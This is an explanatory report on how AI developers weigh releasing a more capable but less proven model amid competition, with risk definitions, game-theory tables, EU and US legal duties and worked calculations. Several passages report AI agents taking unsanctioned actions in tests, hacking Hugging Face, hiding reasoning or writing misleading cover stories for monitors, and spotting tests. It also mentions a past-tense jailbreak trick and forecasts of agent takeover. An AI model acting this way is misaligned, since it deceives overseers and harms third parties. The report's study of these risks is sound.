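# Deciding Whether to Deploy a Less Safe but More Capable AI System When Rivals Are Competing

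## The decision and the ideas it rests on

AI companies sometimes finish a system that is more capable than anything they have released but have weaker evidence than usual that it is safe. They can release it immediately, or they can test it further and add protections, at the risk that a competitor releases something similar first. An early release can bring customers, revenue and influence over how the technology develops, but it can also give many people access to a dangerous system sooner than necessary.

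The choice became public in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI slowed the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out critical cyberattack abilities. Anthropic, its close competitor, said that its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). At the start of September, OpenAI announced that it would soon release Astra broadly but would at first limit the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

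In this report, the developer is the company making the decision, and a rival is a competitor whose behaviour the developer cannot fully observe. Deployment means putting a system to use. It is external if customers or the public can use the system and internal if only the developer can. For example, Anthropic used its stronger "Model 2" internally without plans to release it (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Safeguards are measures that reduce the harm a system can do. They include usage filters, limits on who gets access, protection against theft, and alignment training, which aims to make a system pursue the goals its developer intends.

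### Why more capability can come with less safety

A new system gains its abilities during training, but evidence about its safety builds up slowly afterwards. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that tests before release do not reliably predict how a system will behave in the world. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testers can miss a dangerous ability. Simple tricks, such as putting a harmful request into the past tense, can defeat safety training. An older model has at least had months of use in which its failures could appear.

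Safeguards also have drawbacks. Filters on a model's inputs and outputs need extra computing power, and rules strict enough to stop attackers can block legitimate researchers too. Anthropic's September 2026 update to its Fable and Mythos models was partly a response to complaints that the earlier versions refused too readily. A developer that relaxes its filters in response to such complaints may please most of its customers but also help a few attackers.

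More capable systems also pose hazards that weaker ones could not. A program that only writes text can mislead its reader, but an AI agent, which carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision, can also break into another company's network. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The actions, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the models of 2023 were too weak to act coherently as agents or to deceive anyone significantly.

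A more capable AI system can be safer than its predecessor in ordinary conversation while being more dangerous in the worst case. Bengio and colleagues report that AI systems have generally become more reliable and that many kinds of error have become rarer.

### Misuse, accidents and loss of control

Misuse is harm that a person does deliberately with a system's help, for instance by writing malicious software or planning a biological attack. The amount of misuse a release causes depends on how many ill-intentioned people gain access, how well the safeguards hold, and whether those people could get equal help elsewhere. In 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A rival's behaviour directly affects the risk of misuse, because an attacker needs help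 from only one company's system.

Accidents happen without ill intent, as when a system invents a fact, writes faulty code or gives bad medical advice, and somebody relies on it. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19 percent of medical questions. The number of accidents grows with use. If one use in a million leads to a serious injury, a trial with a thousand uses will probably produce none, while a billion uses will produce about a thousand. A small release therefore limits the damage, but it may be too small to reveal the problem.

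Loss of control means that a system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. The number of customers matters much less for this risk, because loss of control can begin on the developer's own computers. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the abilities for such a scenario. Some months later, during testing, OpenAI's agents hacked into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei wrote in September that within six to twelve months, a more capable but equally badly aligned group of agents might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked machines. That is one executive's forecast from an incident that did little economic damage, but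 the agents in that incident did attack targets that nobody had asked them to attack.

Catastrophic risk is the probability of the most severe harms from AI over a stated period. The threshold for "most severe" varies by author. The survey of 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used examples such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. For risks that build up over time, analysts use a hazard rate, which is the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Gan (2026) calculates in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that a hazard rate of 1 percent a month gives about an 11 percent probability of catastrophe over a year.

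When several companies have dangerous systems, "the risk" can mean absolute, total or marginal risk. Suppose a rival's released model carries a 2 percent chance of catastrophe over the coming year, and the developer's new system would carry a 3 percent chance if it were the only one in the world. The 3 percent is the new system's absolute risk. Suppose also that with both systems in use the chance is 4 percent rather than 5, because some attackers could use either. The 4 percent is the total risk, the probability of catastrophe from all developers' systems together. The developer's release raises the total from 2 to 4 percent, so its marginal risk, measured against the rival's model as the baseline, is 2 percentage points. A developer that quotes only the marginal risk leaves out the harm that people could do with its system but could also do with the rival's.

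### Expected value, games and equilibria

The expected value of a choice is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. If a release has a 90 percent chance of gaining $10 million and a 10 percent chance of losing $50 million, its expected value is 9 − 5 = $4 million. If the chance of the loss is 20 percent instead, the expected value is 8 − 10 = −$2 million, so a modest error in estimating the risk can reverse the decision.

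A game, in the technical sense, is any situation in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. In the made-up example below, two companies, a developer and its rival, each decide whether to finish testing or release early. The first number in each cell is the developer's payoff and the second is the rival's.

| | Rival finishes testing | Rival releases early |
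|---|---|---|
| **Developer finishes testing** | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| **Developer releases early** | 8, 2 | 4, 4 |

A dominant strategy gives a player a better result than any alternative, whatever the other players do. Releasing early is dominant here because the developer gets 8 instead of 6 if the rival finishes testing, and 4 instead of 2 if the rival releases early. The rival has the same payoffs.

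An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. In the table, the equilibrium is for both companies to release early, because a company that went back to testing by itself would drop from 4 to 2. Both would prefer the cell where each gets 6, but neither can reach it alone. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the same problem, in which one company cuts safety testing to gain ground, the others match it, and all end up in about the same relative positions, with less safety than they would like.

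The trap depends on the payoffs, though. If it were so dangerous for both companies to release early that each got 1 instead of 4, releasing early would no longer be dominant. The developer would do best to release early only if its rival finished testing, so it would need to know what the rival was going to do.

The best choice can also depend on whether a company considers a single round or the whole race. In the two-company race in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a "Safe" move advances a company by 1 step at a cost, and an "Unsafe" move advances it by 1.5 steps. Unsafe strictly dominates Safe within any single round, but unsafe moves also build up a risk of a setback, which only the eventual winner (or tied winners) must face.

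### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

A safety framework is a company's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to safeguards. The first dates from September 2023, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Nine of the twelve policies included conditions for halting deployment, and eight included them for halting development. Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company rewrote in 2026.

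Most frameworks rest on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. OpenAI's 2025 framework had two levels, "High" and "Critical". In biology, a model reached High if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat, and Critical if, for example, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI required safeguards before deploying a model at either level, and for Critical models it also required them during development. OpenAI said Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

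A threshold is defined by what a system can do, so knowing that a system has crossed it does not establish how likely a disaster is. Bengio and colleagues note that the frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk limits used in aviation and nuclear power. Some frameworks also contain a competitor clause, which makes the required safeguards depend on what rivals do.

### Two unknowns and two points of view

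A developer deciding whether to release is uncertain about how dangerous its own system is and about what its rival will do. Tests, attacks by hired experts and limited trials can reduce the uncertainty about the system. Only news of the rival's plans and progress can reduce the uncertainty about the rival, and the developer gets this news after a monitoring lag, the time between a rival's action and the moment others can observe it. The argument that "somebody will release it anyway" confuses the two uncertainties, because a developer that learned for certain that its rival would release next week would know no more than before about the dangers of its own system.

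In early 2026, the US Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's Claude after a dispute over safety limits, and hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, as Axios reported in *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). This is good evidence that a customer can replace a supplier quickly, but weak evidence that a rival has, or would release, a system with the same dangerous abilities.

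The developer's interest can also conflict with society's. Suppose a release would earn the developer $2 billion and give its customers $3 billion in benefits, but has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected cost of the disaster is $10 billion, but the developer can lose no more than its own worth, say $100 billion, so its expected loss is only $1 billion. The release therefore has an expected value of +$1 billion for the developer and −$5 billion for society. A developer may also delay a release that would benefit society, such as a safe medical system that is worth far more to patients than to the company.

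Gan builds the same idea into a model of competing labs, in which each lab gains from arriving earlier but considers only its own share of the hazard its speed adds. Gan also separates the labs' joint interest from society's, since even a rule that served all the labs perfectly would leave out customers' gains and everyone else's losses. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed saw a similar mismatch, because they considered AI developers and governments most responsible for addressing the risks, and AI users and the general public most exposed to them. On average, they estimated a 16.6 percent chance of a catastrophe from competitive racing within five years if nobody adds new protections, though this estimate rests on opinion and not on a record of past disasters.

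Developers often give private and public reasons at once. Fortune (2026) reported that Marks, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in 2026, said companies keep building out of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Commercial pressure is a private reason, while fear of a careless competitor can be a public one only if the developer's release would reduce the harm that competitor does. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a leading company can pull others towards better safety practice, but concedes that being in the lead also accelerates the field. In this debate, racing means developing at full speed, and pacing means increasing capability only as fast as safety improves.

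### The situation in December 2026

Several companies are close together at the frontier. A developer's lead is how far ahead of its nearest rival it is, in capability or in time. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines many tests into an Intelligence Index, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 65 points (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second on 17 November, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Amodei says US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026).

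Public rankings cover only released models, and the strongest models are now internal. Citing more than two dozen sources, Mills reported on 24 November that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. The sources are anonymous and Mills doesn't say how many employees share this view, so the report shows that the doubt is serious but not how common it is. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us".

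## Listing the lawful options between full release and holding back

A developer that doubts whether its new system is safe enough has several options between releasing it and shelving it. It can block some functions, choose its customers, keep the system for its own staff, or wait. It can also combine these options or move from one to another as evidence comes in. The table lists six options, from most to least exposure to the outside world.

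| Option | Competitive value it keeps | Harm it reduces | Harm it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | All | None, beyond the effect of the system's safety training | Misuse, accidents and loss of control |
| Release with the riskiest functions blocked | Most, except in the blocked fields | Misuse in the blocked fields | Misuse by people who get past the blocks, accidents, loss of control |
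| Access for vetted users | Specialist customers and what they report back | Most misuse, and accidents among the general public | Misuse by insiders or thieves, loss of control |
| Internal use only | Faster research and product development | Misuse by outsiders, accidents among customers | Loss of control, theft, misuse by staff |
| Delayed release | Internal use now, and sales later if rivals are slow | All three, if the developer uses the time well | The same as internal use, for as long as the delay lasts |
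| Not training the system | The money and computing power saved | All three, from this system | Harm from existing systems and from rivals |

### Full release

A full release lets anyone use all of the system's capabilities. The most exposed form is an open-weight release, in which the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone can run a copy. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), developers cannot recall such a model, and users can bypass its built-in safeguards by training it further or wording requests cleverly.

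A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access can tighten a filter, ban a customer or switch the system off after release. In 2026, for instance, customers lost access to Fable 5 until Anthropic restored it, according to the notices in the company's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Switching a system off can prevent further attacks, though it cannot undo earlier ones. Control after release matters more when the developer is less certain that its system is safe.

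### One model with two levels of access

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 is available to all users and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in a review of the models' safety documentation that the only difference is Mythos's more permissive safeguards (*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

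Fable's safeguards flag risky queries and pass them to a weaker model. In most Claude applications, flagged cybersecurity queries go to Claude Opus 4.8 and flagged biology queries go to Opus 5, so the customer still gets an answer. By default, Anthropic also keeps Fable users' data for 30 days for safety monitoring, which can help it notice misuse spread over many innocent-looking requests.

Outside the blocked fields, the safeguards seem to reduce performance only slightly. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests AI agents on computer-based research tasks, Fable scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 75.3 percent. This is the only test for which Anthropic reports scores for both versions in its results table. With its safeguards on, Fable also scored 49.1 percent on the programming test FrontierCode 2.0, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 42.8 percent. A developer can therefore block the most dangerous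 uses and still compete for most customers.

Legitimate users in the blocked fields are affected more than other users. When Anthropic launched the first Fable and Mythos pair in June, it tuned the safeguards conservatively "to release the model both safely and quickly", according to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic expected the safeguards to catch some harmless requests, and they triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. A developer that cannot yet tell harmful requests from harmless ones can release earlier by blocking both and refine its filters afterwards.

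Blocking functions does much less to prevent accidents and loss of control. If Fable writes faulty code for an accounting program, a biology or cybersecurity filter probably won't catch it. A filter that screens for dangerous requests may also miss dangerous actions the system takes while carrying out a harmless request.

Vetted access depends on knowing who the customers are. One test of Mythos 5.2 suggests how much an approved user can gain. Participants worked in expert teams on a scenario about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and 13 of the 16 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for submissions made with Opus 5.5. Somebody who stole an approved researcher's login would get the same speedup. However, no submission has yet scored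 above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, according to the documentation Mowshowitz quotes, so the model was better at speeding up work than at producing workable plans.

Vetting customers also doesn't change how the system itself behaves. Most of the 19 unsanctioned actions that the UK AI Security Institute documented came from Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

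A developer can use these options one after another. From April 2026, Anthropic gave about 150 organisations a preview of Mythos, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). The company had judged the model so disruptive that no existing safeguards were sufficient, yet it released a public version with new safeguards less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). In the meantime, defenders used the preview to find and fix weaknesses in important software. Vetted access can therefore make a later public release safer, even if the model stays the same, because attackers have fewer weaknesses to exploit.

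### Why internal use is not automatically safe

A developer can benefit a good deal from its best model without releasing it. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated in November 2026 that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The model can therefore help build its successor. It can also bring prestige, as when an Anthropic mathematician, with help from an unreleased version of Claude, presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem more than 150 years old.

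Mills reported in November 2026 that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI had debated whether to reserve all future frontier models for internal use. The argument in favour is that outsiders cannot misuse models without access to them. The companies could still share the models' benefits by selling products for business, science and mathematics.

Anthropic replied that its responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of a model as well as the model's release. The record supports this, since unreleased models caused some of the industry's most serious safety incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face. Mills' sources also said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. These sources are anonymous, but if they are right, the developer's staff may be giving a system access to the company's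 code and computers without being able to trust its account of what it is doing.

Limiting the system to internal use is a good response to the risk of misuse, provided that nobody steals the weights, but it does little about the risk of loss of control. A system that pursues its own goals may be able to do the most damage inside the company, where fewer outsiders would notice.

### Waiting, or not training at all

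A delay reduces harm only if the developer uses the time to test and repair the system, or others use it to strengthen their defences. During the delay, staff may still be using the system, and thieves may be trying to copy it from the developer's servers. How much the developer loses by waiting depends heavily on the rival. A month's delay matters little if the nearest competitor is six months behind, but the developer may lose its launch advantage if the competitor is ready now.

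Declining to train a system prevents all three kinds of harm from that system, including any loss of control that might begin during training. The developer gives up the research value as well as the sales, and its rivals may continue. The developer also has to decide before there is a system to test, so it must rely on forecasts of the system's capabilities. A company can also decline temporarily, as Anthropic did in November 2026 when it postponed the main training of its next model.

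### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. The Act presumes a model is in this category if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires the provider to test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity, but it does not specify a maximum acceptable level of risk.

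Providers may sign a voluntary Code of Practice that sets out one way to meet these duties, or show in other ways that they comply with the Act. The European Commission says the code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to a small number of providers, and the drafters assumed there would be about 5 to 15. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

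The central duty for a release decision is Measure 4.2 in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A signatory may proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, or soon will not be, the signatory must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess the model again. The Code's examples of safeguards include staged access, such as access for vetted users only.

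Each signatory writes its own criteria for "acceptable". For the main risks, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, the criteria must include measurable levels based on the model's capabilities. The signatory must also leave a safety margin in case its tests miss something or its safeguards fail.

"Use" in the Code includes the developer's own use, so Measure 4.2 as written still applies if a signatory keeps a dangerous model internal. The law is less clear for a model the company never sells, because Article 2 of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market.

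The Code also affects how quickly a developer can respond to a rival. It describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, so a signatory that began testing only when its rival launched would normally need about four weeks for the evaluations alone. The Code usually requires independent outside evaluators too. The signatory must also send a report on the model to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, by the time of release. The office can accept the full report up to 15 business days late if the signatory acts in good faith and provides an interim version.

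The Code gives developers only limited room to rely on comparisons with other companies' models. Commitment 6 exempts a model from security measures against theft and unauthorised access if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, since protecting it would achieve little when a thief could get a better one free. A rival's closed model does not count, however poorly the rival protects it, so a developer whose model is more capable than every open-weight model cannot use the exemption.

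For safety measures, such as filters and refusals, the position is less clear, according to Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*. Their co-author Markus Anderljung was one of the vice-chairs who drafted the Code. The Code does let a signatory skip some steps, including outside evaluation, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, but the conditions are strict:

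- The new model must score no higher than the reference model on tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from negligible or harmless differences.
- The reference model must have been on the market before the Code appeared, or have passed a full risk assessment with a report to the AI Office.
- The signatory must know enough about the reference model to assess it fully, which for another company's model includes access to its weights.
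- The signatory must have no other reasonable grounds to think that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

A substantially more capable system fails the first condition, and a rival's closed model will usually fail the third. It is unclear whether a signatory could include a comparison with rivals in its own definition of acceptable risk. Measure 4.2 refers to the risks "stemming from the model", which suggests absolute risk, but the Code does not expressly forbid the comparison.

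### What US law requires

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025). Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than a specified amount of computing power and have revenues above $500 million. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, these companies must write, publish and follow a framework for dealing with catastrophic harms. They must also publish a transparency report before or when they make a new model available. The statute also requires them to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models.

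SB 53 makes a company's own framework binding, but it sets no level of risk above which a release is illegal. A company that breaks its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). A developer that expected to earn $2 billion from an early release might treat a single $1 million fine as a minor cost.

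SB 53 also lets a company make its framework easier to comply with, provided that it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The original commitments may also be vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of twelve companies' policies, found that providers tend to commit to "developing" safeguards and seldom specify them in advance, so it would be hard to prove that a company had broken such a commitment. If the framework contains a competitor clause, a developer that weakens its safeguards under that clause may still be complying with the framework.

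Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and later signed amendments that align it with California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Large developers will then have to publish frameworks that explain their approach to catastrophic risk. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law, and the Attorney General can also enforce parts of it, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The office can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation, as in California, and $3 million for each later one.

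The federal government may try to overturn both laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so developers must plan to comply unless a court or Congress intervenes.

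*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three proposals by members of Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December 2026. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

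### When several companies contribute to one harm

A release that breaks none of these laws can still lead to a lawsuit. The developer might argue in its defense that the harm would have happened anyway because a rival's system posed the same risk. This argument relies on the "but-for" test of causation, under which a defendant's conduct counts as a cause of harm only if the harm would not have occurred without it.

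Williams and colleagues use a hypothetical case to show how the defence could fail. A worker has jobs at five asbestos mines that provide no protection, and exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each mining company can truthfully argue that the worker would have become ill even if it had taken precautions, because exposure at the other four mines would still have caused the disease. If courts accepted this argument from every company, nobody would be liable. Courts in some jurisdictions therefore abandon the but-for test in such cases and hold each company responsible.

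The same reasoning could apply if an attacker used one company's model to find a weakness in a hospital's network and another's to write the malicious software. It would not obviously apply to a developer whose system the attacker never used, which would be like a mine that never employed the worker. Williams and colleagues present the case as an analogy, not a full legal analysis, so it shows that the defence is risky but not that it would fail.

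A developer that removes a safeguard because a rival has none may be in a weaker legal position than one that never had the safeguard. By adopting it, the developer showed that it recognised the risk, so it would struggle to convince a court that any resulting harm was unforeseeable.

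## Calculating when an early release lowers total risk

A developer that waits can make its own system safer, but not a rival's. An early release could in principle lower total risk if it made the rival less likely to launch something more dangerous. To judge whether it would, the developer needs to estimate its own system's risk now and after waiting, the risk of the rival's system, and the chance that the rival releases if the developer goes early and if it waits.

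### The basic calculation

Let q be the probability that the rival releases its system. The rival's system then contributes a risk of q times the risk it would carry if released. The world avoids a catastrophe only if neither system causes one. If the two risks are independent, which a later section questions, the chance of avoiding both is the product of the two separate chances, and the total risk is what remains:

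total risk = 1 − (1 − own risk) × (1 − q × rival's risk)

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Releasing now carries a 2 percent risk of catastrophe, and six more months of work would cut that to 0.5 percent. The rival's system carries a 4 percent risk, and there is a 60 percent chance that the rival will release it if the developer waits. All the risks cover the same period. The 0.5 percent has to include any harm the system could do during the six months, either inside the company or after being stolen.

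If the developer waits, the rival's system contributes 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 percent, and the total risk is 1 − 0.995 × 0.976 = 2.89 percent. The table compares this with three ways an early release could turn out.

| Developer's choice | Own risk | Chance that the rival releases (q) | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait six months | 0.5% | 60% | 2.89% |
| Release now, and the rival's plans do not change | 2% | 60% | 4.35% |
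| Release now, and the rival hurries | 2% | 90% | 5.53% |
| Release now, and the rival holds back | 2% | 20% | 2.78% |

Waiting avoids 1.46 percentage points of risk if the rival's plans do not change, even though most of the 2.89 percent comes from the rival. The reduction is almost the same if the rival is certain to release whatever the developer does. Total risk is then 4.48 percent if the developer waits and 5.92 percent if it releases, a difference of 1.44 points. So "somebody will release it anyway" is not a reason to think that an early release is safer. The developer needs to know how much its own release would change the probability that the rival releases, but it does not need a very good forecast of whether the rival will.

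### How much the rival would have to change

In the example, releasing now lowers total risk only if it cuts q from 60 percent to below about 23 percent. When the risks are small, a simple approximation gives nearly the same answer:

required fall in q ≈ (own risk now − own risk after waiting) ÷ rival's risk

Here that is 1.5 ÷ 4, or about 37 percentage points. That is a lot to expect from a single product launch, especially since one could also push the rival to hurry.

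How far q must fall depends heavily on the estimates of how risky the rival's system is and how much safety the developer would gain by waiting. If the rival's system carried a risk of 10 percent instead of 4, the developer would only need to bring q down to about 46 percent. A developer that believes its rival's system is riskier will therefore find it easier to justify an early release, and it usually cannot test that system to check its belief. Likewise, if six months of work would only cut the developer's own risk from 2 percent to 1.8, bringing q down to 55 percent would be enough.

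That second estimate depends partly on how the developer plans to use the time. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time to advance alignment.

Sometimes an early release would raise total risk however the rival responded. Suppose the developer's system carried a 3 percent risk today and the other numbers stayed the same. Total risk after an early release would then be at least 3 percent, even if the rival responded by abandoning its system, which is more than the 2.89 percent from waiting.

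A release could also make the rival's system safer, for example if the rival copied the developer's safeguards. The formula multiplies q by the rival's risk, so a fall in either has the same effect. With q still at 60 percent, the rival's risk would have to drop from 4 percent to about 1.5 percent before an early release lowered the total. If the launch also pushed q up to 90 percent, that risk would have to drop to about 1 percent.

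### Adding the benefits

An early release can be worthwhile even if it raises total risk, because people get the benefits sooner. With q unchanged, an early release raises total risk by 1.46 percentage points, so its expected value is positive only if the benefit is more than 1.46 percent of the loss from a catastrophe. That benefit includes only what people gain from having the system six months earlier, since they would get most of its lifetime value anyway.

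The developer and society can get different answers from this test. In the earlier example, release gains the developer $2 billion and its customers $3 billion, while a catastrophe costs society $1 trillion and the developer at most $100 billion. The developer releases because its $2 billion gain exceeds the $1.46 billion it needs to justify the added risk. For society, the combined gain of $5 billion falls short of the required $14.6 billion, so it would be better off if the developer waited.

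The gap can widen if the release makes the rival hurry. With q at 90 percent, the early release adds 2.64 points of risk, and society would need a benefit of $26.4 billion to justify it. If a catastrophe from either system would wipe the developer out, its threshold rises to $2.64 billion and it should wait. But if each company pays only for the harm its own system does, the developer considers only the 1.5-point difference in its own risk. Its threshold is then $1.5 billion however much the rival hurries, so it releases.

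The developer may also count gains that are not gains to society. If $1.5 billion of its $2 billion comes from customers who would otherwise have paid the rival, that money has only moved from one company to another. Society's benefit is then $3.5 billion instead of $5 billion.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. In the model, once the market exceeds a critical size, companies race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Racing can be rational because a company that stayed out would still be exposed to a catastrophe caused by a rival. So a developer that finds releasing better than waiting has not shown that the release is good, even for itself.

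In the main version of Gan's model, a racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers cumulative hazard (the hazard rate added up over the whole period) by at least 0.083. The lab's impatience and its disregard for other labs' losses account for only 0.0075 of that, and the contest for the prize of arriving first accounts for the rest. Gan set the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at an assumed speed, so these figures only illustrate what could drive a race.

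### Putting a price on a catastrophe

Society's answer also depends on how bad the catastrophe is. A common way to measure this is to ask how much people will pay to reduce their own risk of dying. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which implies about $10 million per life.

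At that price, a catastrophe that killed a million people would cost $10 trillion in lives alone. The early release in the example would need to bring society more than $146 billion in benefits to make up for 1.46 percentage points of extra risk. If the catastrophe killed everyone, the release would need to be worth about $146,000 per person. No ordinary product could bring benefits that large in six months. An early release could pass the test only if the added risk were far smaller, or if AI were about to transform the whole economy.

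### How much risk could faster growth justify?

The economist Charles Jones considers the second possibility in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), a working paper that an economics journal published the following year (Jones, 2024, *The AI Dilemma*). In the working paper's first model, AI raises economic growth to 10 percent a year, but each year of using it carries a fixed chance of human extinction. Society chooses how long to keep using AI.

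Whether society should continue with AI for another year depends on the value of a year of life. Jones puts this at about $250,000 in the United States, or roughly six times the average person's annual consumption. In his example, another year of AI raises consumption by 10 percent. If the risk of extinction is 1 percent a year, the expected loss is 1 percent of six years' consumption, or 6 percent of one year's. The gain is larger, so society should continue. If the risk is 2 percent a year, the expected loss is 12 percent, and society should stop immediately. Jones says that both risk figures are made up, but a difference well within the range of expert disagreement can reverse the decision.

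If society continues, people become richer and value each year of life more. With a risk of 1 percent a year, society should stop when a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption. How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, which economists measure with a coefficient called γ (gamma). In this model, risk aversion describes how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. With γ = 1, doubling a person's income adds the same amount of wellbeing however rich they already are. With γ = 2 or more, the gains shrink so fast that wellbeing has an upper limit.

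When γ = 1, the value of a year of life is 6 + ln c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's level. This value reaches ten only when people are 55 times as rich as today. That takes 40 years of rapid growth, with a 33 percent chance of extinction along the way. When γ = 2, the value is 7c − 1, which reaches ten when people are 57 percent richer than today. That takes about four and a half years, with a 4 percent chance of extinction. When γ = 3, the accepted risk falls to 2 percent.

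In a second model, society faces the whole risk once, when it adopts the AI. Jones calculates the largest risk worth taking under several assumptions about what the AI would bring.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% annual growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

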